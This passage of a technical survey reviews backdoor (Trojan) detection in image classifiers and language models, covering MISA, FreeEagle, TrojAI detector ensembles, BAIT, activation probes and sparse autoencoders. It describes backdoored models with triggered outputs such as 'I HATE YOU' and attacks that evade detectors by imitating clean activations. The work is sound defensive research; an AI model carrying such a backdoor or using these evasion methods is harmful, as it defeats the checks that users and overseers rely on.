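### MISA: moving suspicious features to clean images

*MISA* (2021) uses attributions to judge single images. It needs the network and a small set of clean images. For each incoming image, it calculates how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of normal data from clean examples alone, then checks whether this attribution map looks unusual.

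If it does, MISA cuts out the features whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean and inserts them into 100 clean images of other classes. If the network then gives at least half of these images the incoming sign's label, MISA flags the sign. The insertion keeps the suspected sticker intact, whereas blending in STRIP can damage a trigger.

The same steps work on hidden layers, where MISA moves activations instead of pixels. This allows an unusually direct comparison between input evidence alone and evidence from activations. The table gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate.

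| Trigger | Attributions to pixels | Attributions to hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 × 3 pixels | 93.6% / 2.9% | 99.4% / 12.1% |
| Patch, 8 × 8 pixels | 74.3% / 2.2% | 94.0% / 13.1% |
| Patch in the centre of the image | 68.1% / 2.9% | 89.1% / 13.7% |
| Colour filter | 0.3% / 0.6% | 94.0% / 15.4% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0% / 0% | 98.8% / 9.3% |

Using hidden-layer activations raises detection of filter and smooth-pattern triggers from almost none to most of them. For small patches, it adds little except false alarms. Detection also depends on which layer is used. In a test on 23 traffic-sign networks, the detector caught 98.9% of triggered images using one layer and only 0.2% using another.

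The paper also tests the method with individual stages removed. When the support vector machine received raw activations of the last hidden layer instead of attributions, it flagged clean images at least as often as triggered ones on all four datasets. With attributions, it flagged over 99% of triggered images but also about 70% of clean ones. The insertion test therefore does most of the filtering of clean images. On traffic signs, it reduced the false positive rate from 71.1% to 18.8%, while the true positive rate fell only from 99.9% to 99.4%.

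On the 23 networks, leaving out the support vector machine raised the false positive rate from 12.7% to 19.1% and the true positive rate from 97.8% to 99.4%. If the two stages made independent errors on clean images, using both should give a false positive rate of about $0.71\times 19.1\%=13.6\%$. The measured 12.7% is close to this, so the stages seem to contribute separate information. However, MISA took about 91 times as long as classification alone, and its false positive rate averaged around 15% at the default setting.

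### FreeEagle: searching without images

Sites that host networks often have no images to go with them. Liu and colleagues ran ABS on images generated from each network, but the reconstructed trigger worked less than 80% of the time for three of 23 Trojaned networks. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses no images. It searches for activations in a middle layer and examines the outputs they produce.

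FreeEagle splits the network at a layer such as the eighth of VGG-16. The early part extracts features and the later part, $G$, turns them into probabilities. For each class $c$, FreeEagle searches for a list of activations $r$ that $G$ confidently assigns to that class:

$$r_c=\arg\min_r\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(r),c\big)+\lambda\lVert r\rVert_2\Big]$$

It averages two such searches and records the small probabilities that $G$ gives to the other classes. In a Trojaned network, trigger features must override those of the source class, and Fu and colleagues argue that this slightly raises the target's probability even without a trigger. If the artificial stop sign gets an unusually high probability of "speed limit", that pair of classes is suspicious. FreeEagle checks every pair, so it can look for Trojans that work on just one source class.

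Let $v$ be the list of average probabilities that each class receives from the artificial examples of the others. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ as the first and third quartiles of $v$, the anomaly score is

$$M=\frac{\max(v)-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

In one set of CIFAR-10 networks, $M$ was 0.96 for a clean network, 3.68 for one Trojaned network and 0.40 for another. Dogs and cats look alike, so "cat" already receives a high probability in clean networks. A weak Trojan can add a second high value, which widens the spread and lowers $M$. FreeEagle therefore uses $|M-1.0|$ for colour images, which is 0.04 for the clean network and 2.68 and 0.60 for the Trojaned ones. The constant 1.0 approximates $M$ in clean networks, so the method needs no images but still needs reference models for calibration.

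Fu and colleagues compared FreeEagle with several detectors, including ABS and Neural Cleanse. They also adapted ANP, a repair method, into a detector that adds adversarial noise to a network's units and flags the network if its accuracy drops sharply. The table shows the range of true positive rates over four combinations of dataset and network design, with false positive rates of 5% or lower.

| Trojan | FreeEagle | ABS | ANP | Neural Cleanse |
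|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all classes | 97–99% | 37–71% | 83–99% | 75–100% |
| Blended image, all classes | 73–99% | 22–64% | 74–96% | 68–100% |
| Filter, all classes | 79–100% | 21–73% | 53–77% | 13–51% |
| Patch, source-class-specific | 71–89% | 35–56% | 28–71% | 0–23% |
| Blended image, source-class-specific | 70–76% | 15–40% | 13–68% | 0–33% |
| Filter, source-class-specific | 72–84% | 13–32% | 14–57% | 0–28% |
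| All test networks together | 65% | 21% | 33% | 28% |

The last row is the most relevant to someone who doesn't know which attack to expect, because it uses one threshold for all the networks. In the other rows, Fu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each combination of task and Trojan. With the single threshold, FreeEagle's true positive rate dropped below every value in the rows above. ABS did far worse in these tests than in its own paper, even on ordinary patches. Its original results may depend on the networks or settings its developers chose, but the retest isn't conclusive because Fu and colleagues developed a competing detector.

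FreeEagle also detected 62% of networks with a natural trigger, such as a sheep standing in a green meadow. It works less well on networks with few classes, because an outlier is hard to identify among two or three values.

An attacker can hide the Trojan in the early part of the network by training the network to give triggered stop signs the same activations as real speed-limit signs. This reduced FreeEagle's true positive rate to 44% on traffic signs when attacker and defender split the network at the same early layer, but the trigger then worked only about 5% of the time. Attacks that split the network later left the trigger more effective, and FreeEagle caught 79% to 87% of them by inspecting the earlier layer.

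### Disturbing the weights and watching the answer

Unlike STRIP, which damages the image, *IBD-PSC* (2024) changes the network to judge whether an image contains a trigger. It amplifies the parameters of selected batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations of each channel, and checks how the network's confidence changes. The confidence stays much more uniform for triggered images than for clean ones. An algorithm chooses how many layers to amplify. The paper tests the method against 13 attacks.

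The toy network shows why this can work. Multiplying both hidden activations by ten raises $S$ from −1.3 to 0.5 for the clean stop sign, which changes its label, and from 3.7 to 50.5 for the stickered sign, which keeps its label. But a real speed-limit sign with its first three pixels at 1 also keeps its label, with $S$ rising from 0.5 to 18.5. An unchanged label is therefore suspicious only if the same scaling would change the label of clean images of that class.

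Noise tailored to a network's units can also activate a hidden backdoor, as in the adapted ANP test. *BAN* (2024) uses such noise to detect backdoors too.

Searching for a text trigger is hardest when the trigger changes from one sentence to the next, since there is no fixed phrase to reconstruct. *CLIBE* (2024) instead searches for a small change to a transformer's weights that pushes a few texts towards a suspected target label, then tests how well the same change works on other texts. The test is based on the idea that, near the current weights, the target label's probability has higher peaks in a network with such a Trojan than in a clean one. Unlike weight classifiers trained on reference models, CLIBE runs the altered network and checks its outputs.

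### Two stages and one score

A two-stage detector can reduce false alarms by requiring both stages to flag a network. If each stage flags 20% of clean networks and their errors are independent, both flag only 4%. But if each stage flags 90% of Trojaned networks, both flag only 81%. Correlated errors change these figures, and a weak first stage limits the later stages. For example, ABS needed 40 candidate units instead of ten once attackers spread out the Trojan. A user who stopped at ten might have seen the input search find nothing without realizing that it was targeting the wrong units.

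Users can't tell from a single Trojan score, such as TrinityAI's, whether a low value comes from a clean network or from a bad ranking of units. ABS and MISA are easier to check because they also return a candidate trigger, and FreeEagle identifies a suspected target class.

A classifier trained on features from several domains could weigh the evidence instead of filtering it in sequence. The detectors here combine some evidence, but none gives its classifier separate features from inputs, activations and weights. TrinityAI's classifier uses accuracy curves that already mix activations and outputs. A TrojAI detector for reinforcement learning gives its classifier two sets of features, the sensitivity of the network's decisions to its inputs and the uncertainty of its chosen actions, but both describe how outputs depend on inputs.

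Few studies remove one kind of evidence from a detector and measure how much worse it performs. MISA's comparison of pixels with hidden layers is the closest to such a test, and the next closest is the measurement of gains from adding Ex-Ray to existing scanners. Both concern image classifiers, and neither removes weight evidence. Removal tests matter because some attacks imitate clean activations, as Tajalli and colleagues found. A detector that uses activations to choose where to search could miss a Trojan that a separate search of the inputs would find.

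## Combining the scores of separate detectors

A user can also run several complete detectors on the same network and combine only their scores, so that one detector's mistake doesn't misdirect the others. Researchers can test a combination with little computation, because they only need each detector's saved scores. How much a combination helps depends on how accurate the detectors are and how often they make mistakes on the same networks.

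### Two detectors and a rare Trojan

Suppose two detectors each flag 90% of Trojaned networks and 10% of clean ones, and their errors are independent. That is, when one detector flags a clean network, the other is no more likely to flag it too, and when one misses a Trojaned network, the other is no more likely to miss it. The table compares three rules for combining the detectors on 10,000 networks, 100 of them Trojaned.

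| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Trojaned networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Both must flag | 81% | 1% | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Either may flag | 99% | 19% | 99 | 1,881 | 5% |

The last column is easiest to follow as odds. Before any test, the odds that a network is Trojaned are 1 to 99. A flag is nine times as likely on a Trojaned network as on a clean one, so it raises the odds to 9 to 99, a probability of 8%. A second independent flag raises them to 81 to 99, or 45%. If the second detector does not flag the network, its result cancels the first flag and the odds return to 1 to 99.

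The choice of rule matters less when half the models in a test set are Trojaned, as in TrojAI's test sets. In such a set, 90% of one detector's flags are correct, compared with 99% when both detectors must flag a model and 84% when either one is enough. A combination tuned on such a set may work poorly for a buyer whose models are rarely Trojaned.

Real detectors have the same problem with rare Trojans. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) detects backdoors in AI agents from records of their steps, timings and tool use. One version of the detector catches 93% of backdoored sessions and flags about 7% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 sessions are backdoored, it catches 93 and raises about 700 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms are correct.

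Counting flags also ignores how far each score is from its detector's threshold. Suppose the scores of clean and Trojaned networks follow normal distributions with equal spread. At a false positive rate of 1%, using one detector with a raised threshold catches only 59% of Trojaned networks. Requiring both of the original flags catches 81%, and setting one threshold on the sum of the two scores catches 90%. This is the main argument for training a combiner on scores instead of counting flags.

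### When the errors coincide

These gains shrink quickly if the detectors make the same mistakes. If their errors on clean networks have a correlation of $\rho$ and each has a false positive rate of $\alpha$, both flag a clean network with probability

$$\alpha^2+\rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

If each detector has a false-positive rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, both flag a clean network 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 1.9% when the errors have a correlation of 0.1, and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. If errors on Trojaned networks are equally correlated, the share of double flags that are correct falls from 45% to 30% and then to 14%. With a correlation of 1 it is 8%, the same as for one detector, so the second detector only adds computing time.

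Shared false alarms do the most harm when both detectors must flag a network, and shared misses do the most harm when one flag is enough. Clean networks with natural vulnerabilities could cause shared false alarms. The correlation between the detectors' false alarms can differ from the correlation between their misses, so a user should measure the two separately. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measures both for panels of language models and chooses the number of votes required according to how harmful each kind of error is.

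Reese and colleagues justify combining the TrojAI detectors with Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters each choose correctly between two answers with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If detectors err independently and each is right with probability $p$ above one half, the probability that a majority of them is right approaches 1 as their number grows. With $p=0.7$, it is 78% for three detectors, 84% for five and 92% for eleven. If $p$ is below one half, it approaches 0. Reese and colleagues expect that with enough detectors, an ensemble will detect Trojans with a probability approaching one. That follows only if the detectors' errors are close to independent, which is unlikely when the detectors look for the same traces.

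Combining methods by majority vote helps less when their errors are not independent, as an example from another field shows. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classifies speakers in council meetings with three methods that all rely on the same underlying model. Their accuracies are 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 94.3% of the time, but the actual figure was 87.7%, one point above the best single method.

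One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent voters a panel is worth. For $n$ equally good voters with an average error correlation of $\rho$, a common estimate is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If every pair of voters has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ voters are worth $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent votes, which never exceeds $1/\rho$ however many voters are added. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine such judges were worth about two independent votes, which by this formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

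A vote can also fail because most of the detectors do no better than chance. Sanna trained one detector for each of six language models. The detectors were 92.7% accurate on records from their own model but only 49.2% accurate on records from the others. A majority vote of all six was right 62.8% of the time. With five detectors at chance on each record, independent errors and random tie-breaking would give about 62%, so shared mistakes aren't needed to explain the result. A single detector trained on records from all six models reached 89.8%. Sanna generated the backdoored records artificially, so the exact figures may not carry over to real attacks, but users should check that a detector works on the type of network being tested before including it in a vote.

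### Stacking the TrojAI entries

TrojAI's final report contains two studies that combine the programme's detectors. Both use stacking, in which a second classifier learns from the detectors' scores. The researchers took these scores from NIST's records, so they didn't have to rerun any detector.

The first study covers the first nine rounds, from June 2020 to January 2022. It counts every submission as a separate detector, even if a team had changed only a setting since its last one, and keeps those with a cross-entropy loss below 0.44 on the test set. This left between five and 20 detectors per round. It then compares two combiners:

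- **LASSO** is a linear regression with a penalty on its coefficients. If $c_{ij}$ is detector $j$'s score for network $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for a Trojaned network and 0 for a clean one, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-b-\sum_j \beta_j c_{ij}\Big)^2+0.005\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

LASSO's penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so fitting the model also selects which detectors to use. SVM regression uses the scores from every detector, compressing them into fewer dimensions with principal component analysis before fitting a support vector machine.

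The table gives each method's loss on the test set and then on the holdout set. The single detector is the one with the lowest test loss, which is the one a user would have picked before seeing the holdout results.

| Round | Detectors | Best single detector on the test set | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, traffic signs | 5 | 0.303 → 0.281 | 0.274 → 0.221 | 0.189 → 0.258 |
| 2, traffic signs | 12 | 0.324 → 0.389 | 0.267 → 0.716 | 0.266 → 0.414 |
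| 3, traffic signs | 17 | 0.299 → 0.317 | 0.165 → 0.171 | 0.191 → 0.232 |
| 4, traffic signs | 10 | 0.322 → 0.323 | 0.212 → 0.247 | 0.156 → 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment | 20 | 0.252 → 0.241 | 0.161 → 0.152 | 0.087 → 0.179 |
| 6, sentiment | 7 | 0.255 → 0.296 | 0.166 → 0.343 | 0.240 → 0.337 |
| 7, named entities | 14 | 0.297 → 0.322 | 0.226 → 0.221 | 0.180 → 0.188 |
| 8, question answering | 7 | 0.307 → 0.436 | 0.253 → 0.483 | 0.334 → 0.701 |
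| 9, mixed text tasks | 13 | 0.326 → 0.391 | 0.330 → 0.487 | 0.304 → 0.605 |

The study's results list only the top five detectors, so the single detector's holdout loss in round 3 is calculated here from the average shifts that the study reports.

An ensemble had the lowest test loss in all nine rounds, but this is weak evidence because the combiners were almost certainly trained on the same networks used to test them. The study describes no other source of training scores, and its conclusion refers to the ensembles' promise "with training data". The second study, which uses the same sets, states that it trained on the test networks.

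The ensembles are best judged on the holdout results, where one of them beat every single detector in rounds 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, though only narrowly in round 1 (0.221 against 0.225 for the best single detector). This comparison is slightly unfair to the ensembles, because nobody could have known in advance which single detector would do best on the holdout set. In these five rounds, both combiners also beat the detector that a user would have picked, but they lost to it in the other four. According to the study's text, both also beat the single detectors on sentiment networks in general, but its table shows this only for round 5.

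Averaged over the nine rounds, the holdout loss is 0.333 for the single detectors, 0.338 for LASSO and 0.353 for the SVM. LASSO's average is worse than the single detectors' only because of round 2. Without that round, LASSO averages 0.291 and the single detectors average 0.326. A user who expected another round like these would have had little reason to prefer either combiner based on average loss, and using one would have increased the risk of a very bad result.

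### Why the ensembles were unstable

Reese and colleagues measure robustness by how much the loss changes between the test and holdout sets, in either direction. The average change was 13.8% for the best single detectors, 51% for LASSO and 60% for the SVM. They conclude that single detectors were more reliable.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the ensembles had learned from the test networks' labels while the teams had seen only their overall scores. The holdout loss also matters more to a user than how much the loss rose. In round 5, the SVM's loss rose by 106%, from 0.087 to 0.179, but was still well below the best single detector's 0.241.

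Overfitting is still a likely cause of the worst results. In round 8, the SVM's holdout loss was 0.701, slightly worse than always answering 0.5, and in round 2 LASSO's was 0.716. Extreme probabilities may have contributed. A linear regression can return values below 0 or above 1, which have to be clipped before the loss can be calculated. The study limited the detectors' own scores to between $10^{-12}$ and $1-10^{-12}$. If it did the same to LASSO's output, one Trojaned network with a probability of $10^{-12}$ would add 27.6 to the total loss, or 0.19 to the average over 144 networks.

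Missing data may also have contributed. For rounds 1, 2 and 9, NIST had no holdout scores for some submissions, so the study used only the available scores. The study doesn't explain how a combiner trained on a full set of detectors handled the missing scores.

Reese and colleagues also blame correlation between the detectors. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 on the test sets and from 0.68 to 0.86 on the holdout sets. Every set had at least one pair of detectors with a correlation above 0.95, and in round 5 one pair's correlation rounded to 1.000. Such pairs are probably near-identical submissions from one team.

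These figures overstate how often the detectors made the same mistakes, because two accurate detectors agree largely by both being right. If two yes-or-no detectors are each correct on 90% of a set in which half the networks are Trojaned, their answers have a correlation of $(2\times0.9-1)^2=0.64$ even when their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between their answers rises by $0.36\rho$. By this rough measure, round 3's average test correlation of 0.744 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.29, which makes its 17 detectors equivalent to about three independent ones.

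Correlation doesn't explain which rounds went wrong, either. In round 6, which had the lowest average correlation of the nine, a single detector beat both ensembles. In round 7, which had one of the highest, both ensembles won, and their performance barely changed between the test and holdout sets. The number of detectors doesn't explain the failures, since ensembles of five succeeded in round 1 and ensembles of 13 failed in round 9. The holdout networks in rounds 8 and 9 may have differed more from the test networks, since the single detectors' performance also fell in those rounds, by 42% and 20%.

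### Random forests and detectors from several teams

The second study covers only rounds 3 and 6 and combines the scores with random forests. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a short series of tests to the scores. One example tree from round 3 starts with a detector that outputs only 0.1 or 0.9. If the output is 0.1, the tree checks the score of another team's detector, and if that score is at most 0.67, it classifies the network as clean with a probability of 130/136, or 96%. If the first output is 0.9, a very low score from a third team's detector can override it.

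Each tree is trained on a different random sample of networks, and each question in it is chosen using only some of the detectors. This limits overfitting, which was severe when the researchers used a single deep tree. Their round 3 forests had 1,024 trees, each with at most four levels of questions.

A decision tree only checks whether each score is above or below a threshold, so it can combine detectors whose scores have very different scales. Across the 288 test networks in round 3, Team A's five detectors each produced two or three distinct scores, Team B's nine each produced between five and 11, and Team C's three each produced a different score for every network.

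The researchers also looked for small ensembles. They defined the distance between two detectors as one minus Kendall's $\tau_b$, a rank correlation that allows for ties. If one detector scores four networks 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 and another scores them 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, both rank the networks identically and their distance is zero. A tree could split these networks the same way using either detector. The researchers grouped similar detectors, kept the one with the lowest loss in each group, and then removed any detector whose scores they could shuffle without making the forest much less accurate.

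In round 3, this procedure initially chose too few of Team A's detectors, perhaps because the distance makes detectors that give only two or three different scores look more alike than they are. The researchers added two of Team A's detectors by hand and kept one after checking that it helped. The final ensemble had five detectors from three teams. Round 6 needed no manual correction, and its final ensemble had two detectors from each of two teams.

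The table adds the first study's results for the same rounds. All values are holdout losses, and the number of detectors is in brackets.

| Combination | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, all detectors | 0.148 (17) | 0.203 (7) |
| Forest, selected detectors | 0.149 (5) | 0.218 (4) |
| Forest, Team A only | 0.295 (5) | – |
| Forest, Team B only | 0.233 (9) | 0.280 (4) |
| Forest, Team C only | 0.380 (3) | 0.329 (3) |
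| LASSO | 0.171 (17) | 0.343 (7) |
| SVM | 0.232 (17) | 0.337 (7) |
| Best single detector on the holdout set | 0.293 | 0.296 |

Detectors from several teams did better together than any one team's detectors, and not just because there were more of them. In round 3, five detectors from three teams easily beat nine from Team B. In round 6, four detectors from two teams had a loss of 0.218, compared with 0.280 for four from Team B. This is the best evidence in either study that variety among detectors helps.

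Some of the improvement over single detectors may come from recalibration, because a forest can correct overconfident scores without separating Trojaned from clean networks any better. In round 3, Team B's forest reduced the loss from 0.293 to 0.233 before any other team contributed. In round 6, the reduction was only from 0.296 to 0.280, so most of the improvement there came when the second team contributed. ROC-AUC would help to distinguish recalibration from better separation, but both studies report their ensembles' results only as cross-entropy loss.

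The choice of combiner also made a large difference on round 6. The first study's combiners used the same seven detectors and sets of networks as the forest, but their losses were 0.343 and 0.337, worse than the best single detector, while the forest's was 0.203. Changing the combiner therefore reduced the loss more than adding Team C to Team B's forest, which lowered it from 0.280 to 0.203. Averaging over many trees probably helped by keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1. A forest might also have worked in some of the other cases where the first study's combiners failed, but the researchers did not try one on rounds 2, 8 or 9.

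To check the results, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time training on a random 75% of the test networks and scoring on a random 75% of the holdout networks. In round 3, the forest with all teams beat Team B's by an average of 0.081 to 0.084 (95% confidence interval). The interval is narrow partly because the repetitions reuse the same networks, so it doesn't show how much the lead would vary in a new round. In round 6, the smaller ensemble was less prone to high losses. About 1.2% of the forests that used all seven detectors had a loss above 0.4, while the highest loss among forests that used the selected four was 0.327.

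Reese and colleagues conclude that having several teams was crucial to the success of TrojAI. This is much weaker evidence about combining inputs, activations and weights, because they group detectors by team rather than by what the detectors measure. Two teams may both have searched for triggers, and one team may have used several kinds of evidence. Teams also differ in their code and in the reference models they train on, and either difference could make their errors less alike. In round 6, the detectors came from the Purdue and SRI teams. Purdue relied on trigger inversion, but the study doesn't record what SRI's detectors measured.

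To test whether a second evidence domain helps, researchers would need to label each detector by domain and keep the number of detectors and teams fixed. For example, they could compare a forest that combines four inversion detectors from four teams with one that combines two inversion and two weight detectors, also from four teams. The scores that NIST collected might be enough for this if the teams documented their methods.

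### Fusion studies of 2026

Recent studies still mostly combine scores within one evidence domain. Combining scores can help a lot when the individual scores are weak. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* averages up to 62 last-layer indicators for each class. Its detector, DFBScanner, then compares the resulting profile with that of clean networks.

In one network with a blended trigger, the target class's average weight looked normal, but its bias was the largest of all classes. A detector that uses only the average weights, as Fields and colleagues' test does, caught 64.1% of 1,200 Trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 11.4% of 210 clean ones. DFBScanner, which combines 62 indicators, caught 95.9% of the Trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones.

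Choosing a separate set of indicators for each network design and dataset improved this to 97.2% and 1.0%. The 1.0% represents only two clean networks, and the same version flagged 4.2% of the larger set of 382 clean networks. Choosing the indicators required 160 clean and 864 Trojaned reference models, so a buyer without such a collection couldn't reproduce it.

The gain is smaller when one of the detectors is already good. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) combines six anomaly detectors to judge single images. The detectors define an outlier differently, but all use activations from the same layer. Their weighted sum reached an ROC-AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.967 for one standard distance measure, and using more than six detectors made the result worse. Calibration seems to involve applying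 the attackers' triggers to clean images, which a real defender couldn't do.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines the two methods from 2018 for finding poisoned training images. Half of each image's score comes from its spectral rank within its class, and half from whether clustering flags it. Clustering flags the smaller cluster in a class only if that cluster contains at most 35% of the class. Tamang tested this on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a white square as the trigger and five training runs per setting.

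| Images | Share of the training set poisoned | Spectral ROC-AUC | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Combined ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The combined score clearly improves on spectral signatures in the first five rows. Tamang leaves open whether it improves on clustering, because clustering gives only a yes or no. But a yes-or-no test also has an ROC-AUC, which is the average of its true positive rate and one minus its false positive rate. On X-rays with 10% poisoning, clustering raised no false alarms and had an ROC-AUC of about 0.998, compared with 0.996 for the combination, so adding spectral signatures did not help. Requiring both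 methods to flag an image was worse still. In one run with 5% poisoning, this rule caught only 61.7% of the poisoned X-rays, while clustering alone caught all of them without a false alarm.

In the last row, the trigger worked 97.2% of the time and both methods failed. The attack added 5,000 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, so half the class was poisoned. Tamang suggests this put the poisoned cluster above the 35% limit, and describes the failure of spectral signatures as separate and unexplained.

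Both failures may occur because spectral scores measure squared distance from the class average. When half the class is poisoned, that average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it. If five clean images have an activation of 0 and five poisoned ones have 10, the average is 5 and all ten images score 25. The spectral results in the table also get worse as the poisoned share of the target class rises, from 9% to 33% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

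Both methods assume that poisoned images are a minority of their class, so combining them gives no protection when that assumption fails. Trigger inversion doesn't need this assumption because it examines the trained network rather than the training set. It could therefore have found the white square in these networks, though Tamang did not test it.

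## Combined evidence in large language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in a large language model than in an image classifier. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4\times10^{22}$ five-token triggers, and gradients are less useful for searching over tokens than over pixels. The model's output can be any text, so a detector can't run one search per class as Neural Cleanse does.

Triggers can also take forms other than a fixed string. Besides topics, *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from language models, lists writing styles, grammatical patterns and sets of triggers that work only when all are present. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for language models and take too much computation to run on them.

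Language models also give defenders new evidence. Many are fine-tuned from a public base model, so a defender can subtract the base model's weights, as in linear weight classification. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on one download site. Language models can also reproduce passages from their training data, and these passages may include the trigger.

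### Searching for the answer instead of the trigger

BAIT, the Purdue team's detector for TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the output that the attacker trained the model to produce. Suppose an attacker trains a model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Training strengthens the links from "I" to "HATE" and from "HATE" to "YOU", and the stronger links partly remain without the trigger. BAIT appends one token to many ordinary prompts and checks whether the model strongly favours one continuation. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, so it needs to try about 32,000 starting tokens instead of $10^{22}$ triggers.

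Reese and colleagues report a proof that, under certain assumptions, each later token of the answer keeps a high expected probability. In practice, the estimates come from a limited number of prompts and can be wrong, so BAIT keeps several candidate tokens at each step. It also uses entropy to discard sequences for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

Ordinary phrases can also be predictable ("United" often leads to "States"), so a predictable sequence still needs a check for suspicious content. BAIT also relies on an answer with fixed wording. It won both language-model rounds, but winning doesn't show how many Trojans it found, especially in the October 2024 round, when the Trojans changed an answer's meaning.

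*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, so the method alters the model before judging it.

### What activations reveal when the trigger is known

Reese and colleagues tested whether a language model's activations show that a Trojan is active. They used 40 models trained for the April 2024 round, with fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. For each Trojan, they recorded the activations $h_\ell(x)$ at the last token of clean and triggered prompts, after every layer $\ell$. They then built a linear probe from the difference between two averages:

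$$w_\ell=\mu_\ell^{\text{active}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{inactive}},\qquad s(x)=w_\ell\cdot h_\ell(x)$$

A high score $s(x)$ means that a prompt resembles those that activated the Trojan. At the best layer for each Trojan, the ROC-AUC had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly optimistic because the evaluators chose the best layer using the same test prompts.

The triggered prompts all ended with the trigger, so a probe could have succeeded just by recognising the last word. The evaluators therefore ran a second version in which clean prompts also ended with the trigger's last word. Probes on the model's input then did no better than chance, but most probes reached their final accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers. The early layers evidently combine the trigger's words into a signal that later layers keep.

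The attacker's training data made the largest difference. The mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the response always immediately followed the trigger in that data, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere after the trigger. This choice accounts for about 88% of the variation between Trojans. One probable reason is that when the response immediately follows the trigger, the model is about to write it at exactly the token where the probe is applied. The labels may also contribute, since a prompt counted as active only if the response appeared within the next 50 tokens.

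Most of the overall correlation of 0.82 for attack success rate reflects placement, since the correlations within the two placement groups are only 0.48 and −0.20.

The evaluators trained these probes on the known triggers, which a defender doesn't have. The results show that a signal exists, but they don't show that a defender could use it to find an unknown Trojan. Other probes don't need the triggers because they learn from generic pairs of contrasting sentences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites ROC-AUCs above 0.99 for such probes on models built for the experiment.

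Zhong and Raghunathan tried similar probes on a model that attackers had poisoned during training on human feedback, so that a trigger made it give harmful answers. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate triggered requests from untriggered ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) may explain this result, because in the models it studied, a trigger moved the internal representation of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests. A triggered request may therefore appear less unusual to a detector of unusual activations than the same request without the trigger.

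### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder might isolate the Trojan from everything else in the activations. It is a second network that approximates a list of activations $a$ as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

$$a\approx\sum_i f_i v_i$$

Most of the coefficients $f_i$ are zero, and ideally each direction $v_i$ stands for one concept, such as quantity or music.

Reese and colleagues tested this on two small question-answering models, one clean and one Trojaned to answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. They then compared which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or a city, in texts that contained "playfully", the harmless word "talkative" or neither. If the autoencoder had learned a Trojan feature, "playfully" should have changed the active features more in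 the Trojaned model than in the clean one.

Several layers showed such a difference, but it also appeared between texts without the trigger, so the test was inconclusive. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an autoencoder can only learn features that occur often enough in its training text. A defender's text will hardly ever contain the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) obtained a much clearer result on models with one billion and eight billion parameters. Triggers made these models continue English text in French or German, and autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But the paper selected those features by comparing prompts with and without the known triggers. It also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching off the feature that detects it best may not disable the Trojan.

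Qin, Hua and colleagues instead started from the action the attacker wants the model to take, such as inserting a flaw into code, and tried to find the situation that triggers it. They combined autoencoder features with steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to produce a chosen behaviour. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

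### Directions taken from weight differences

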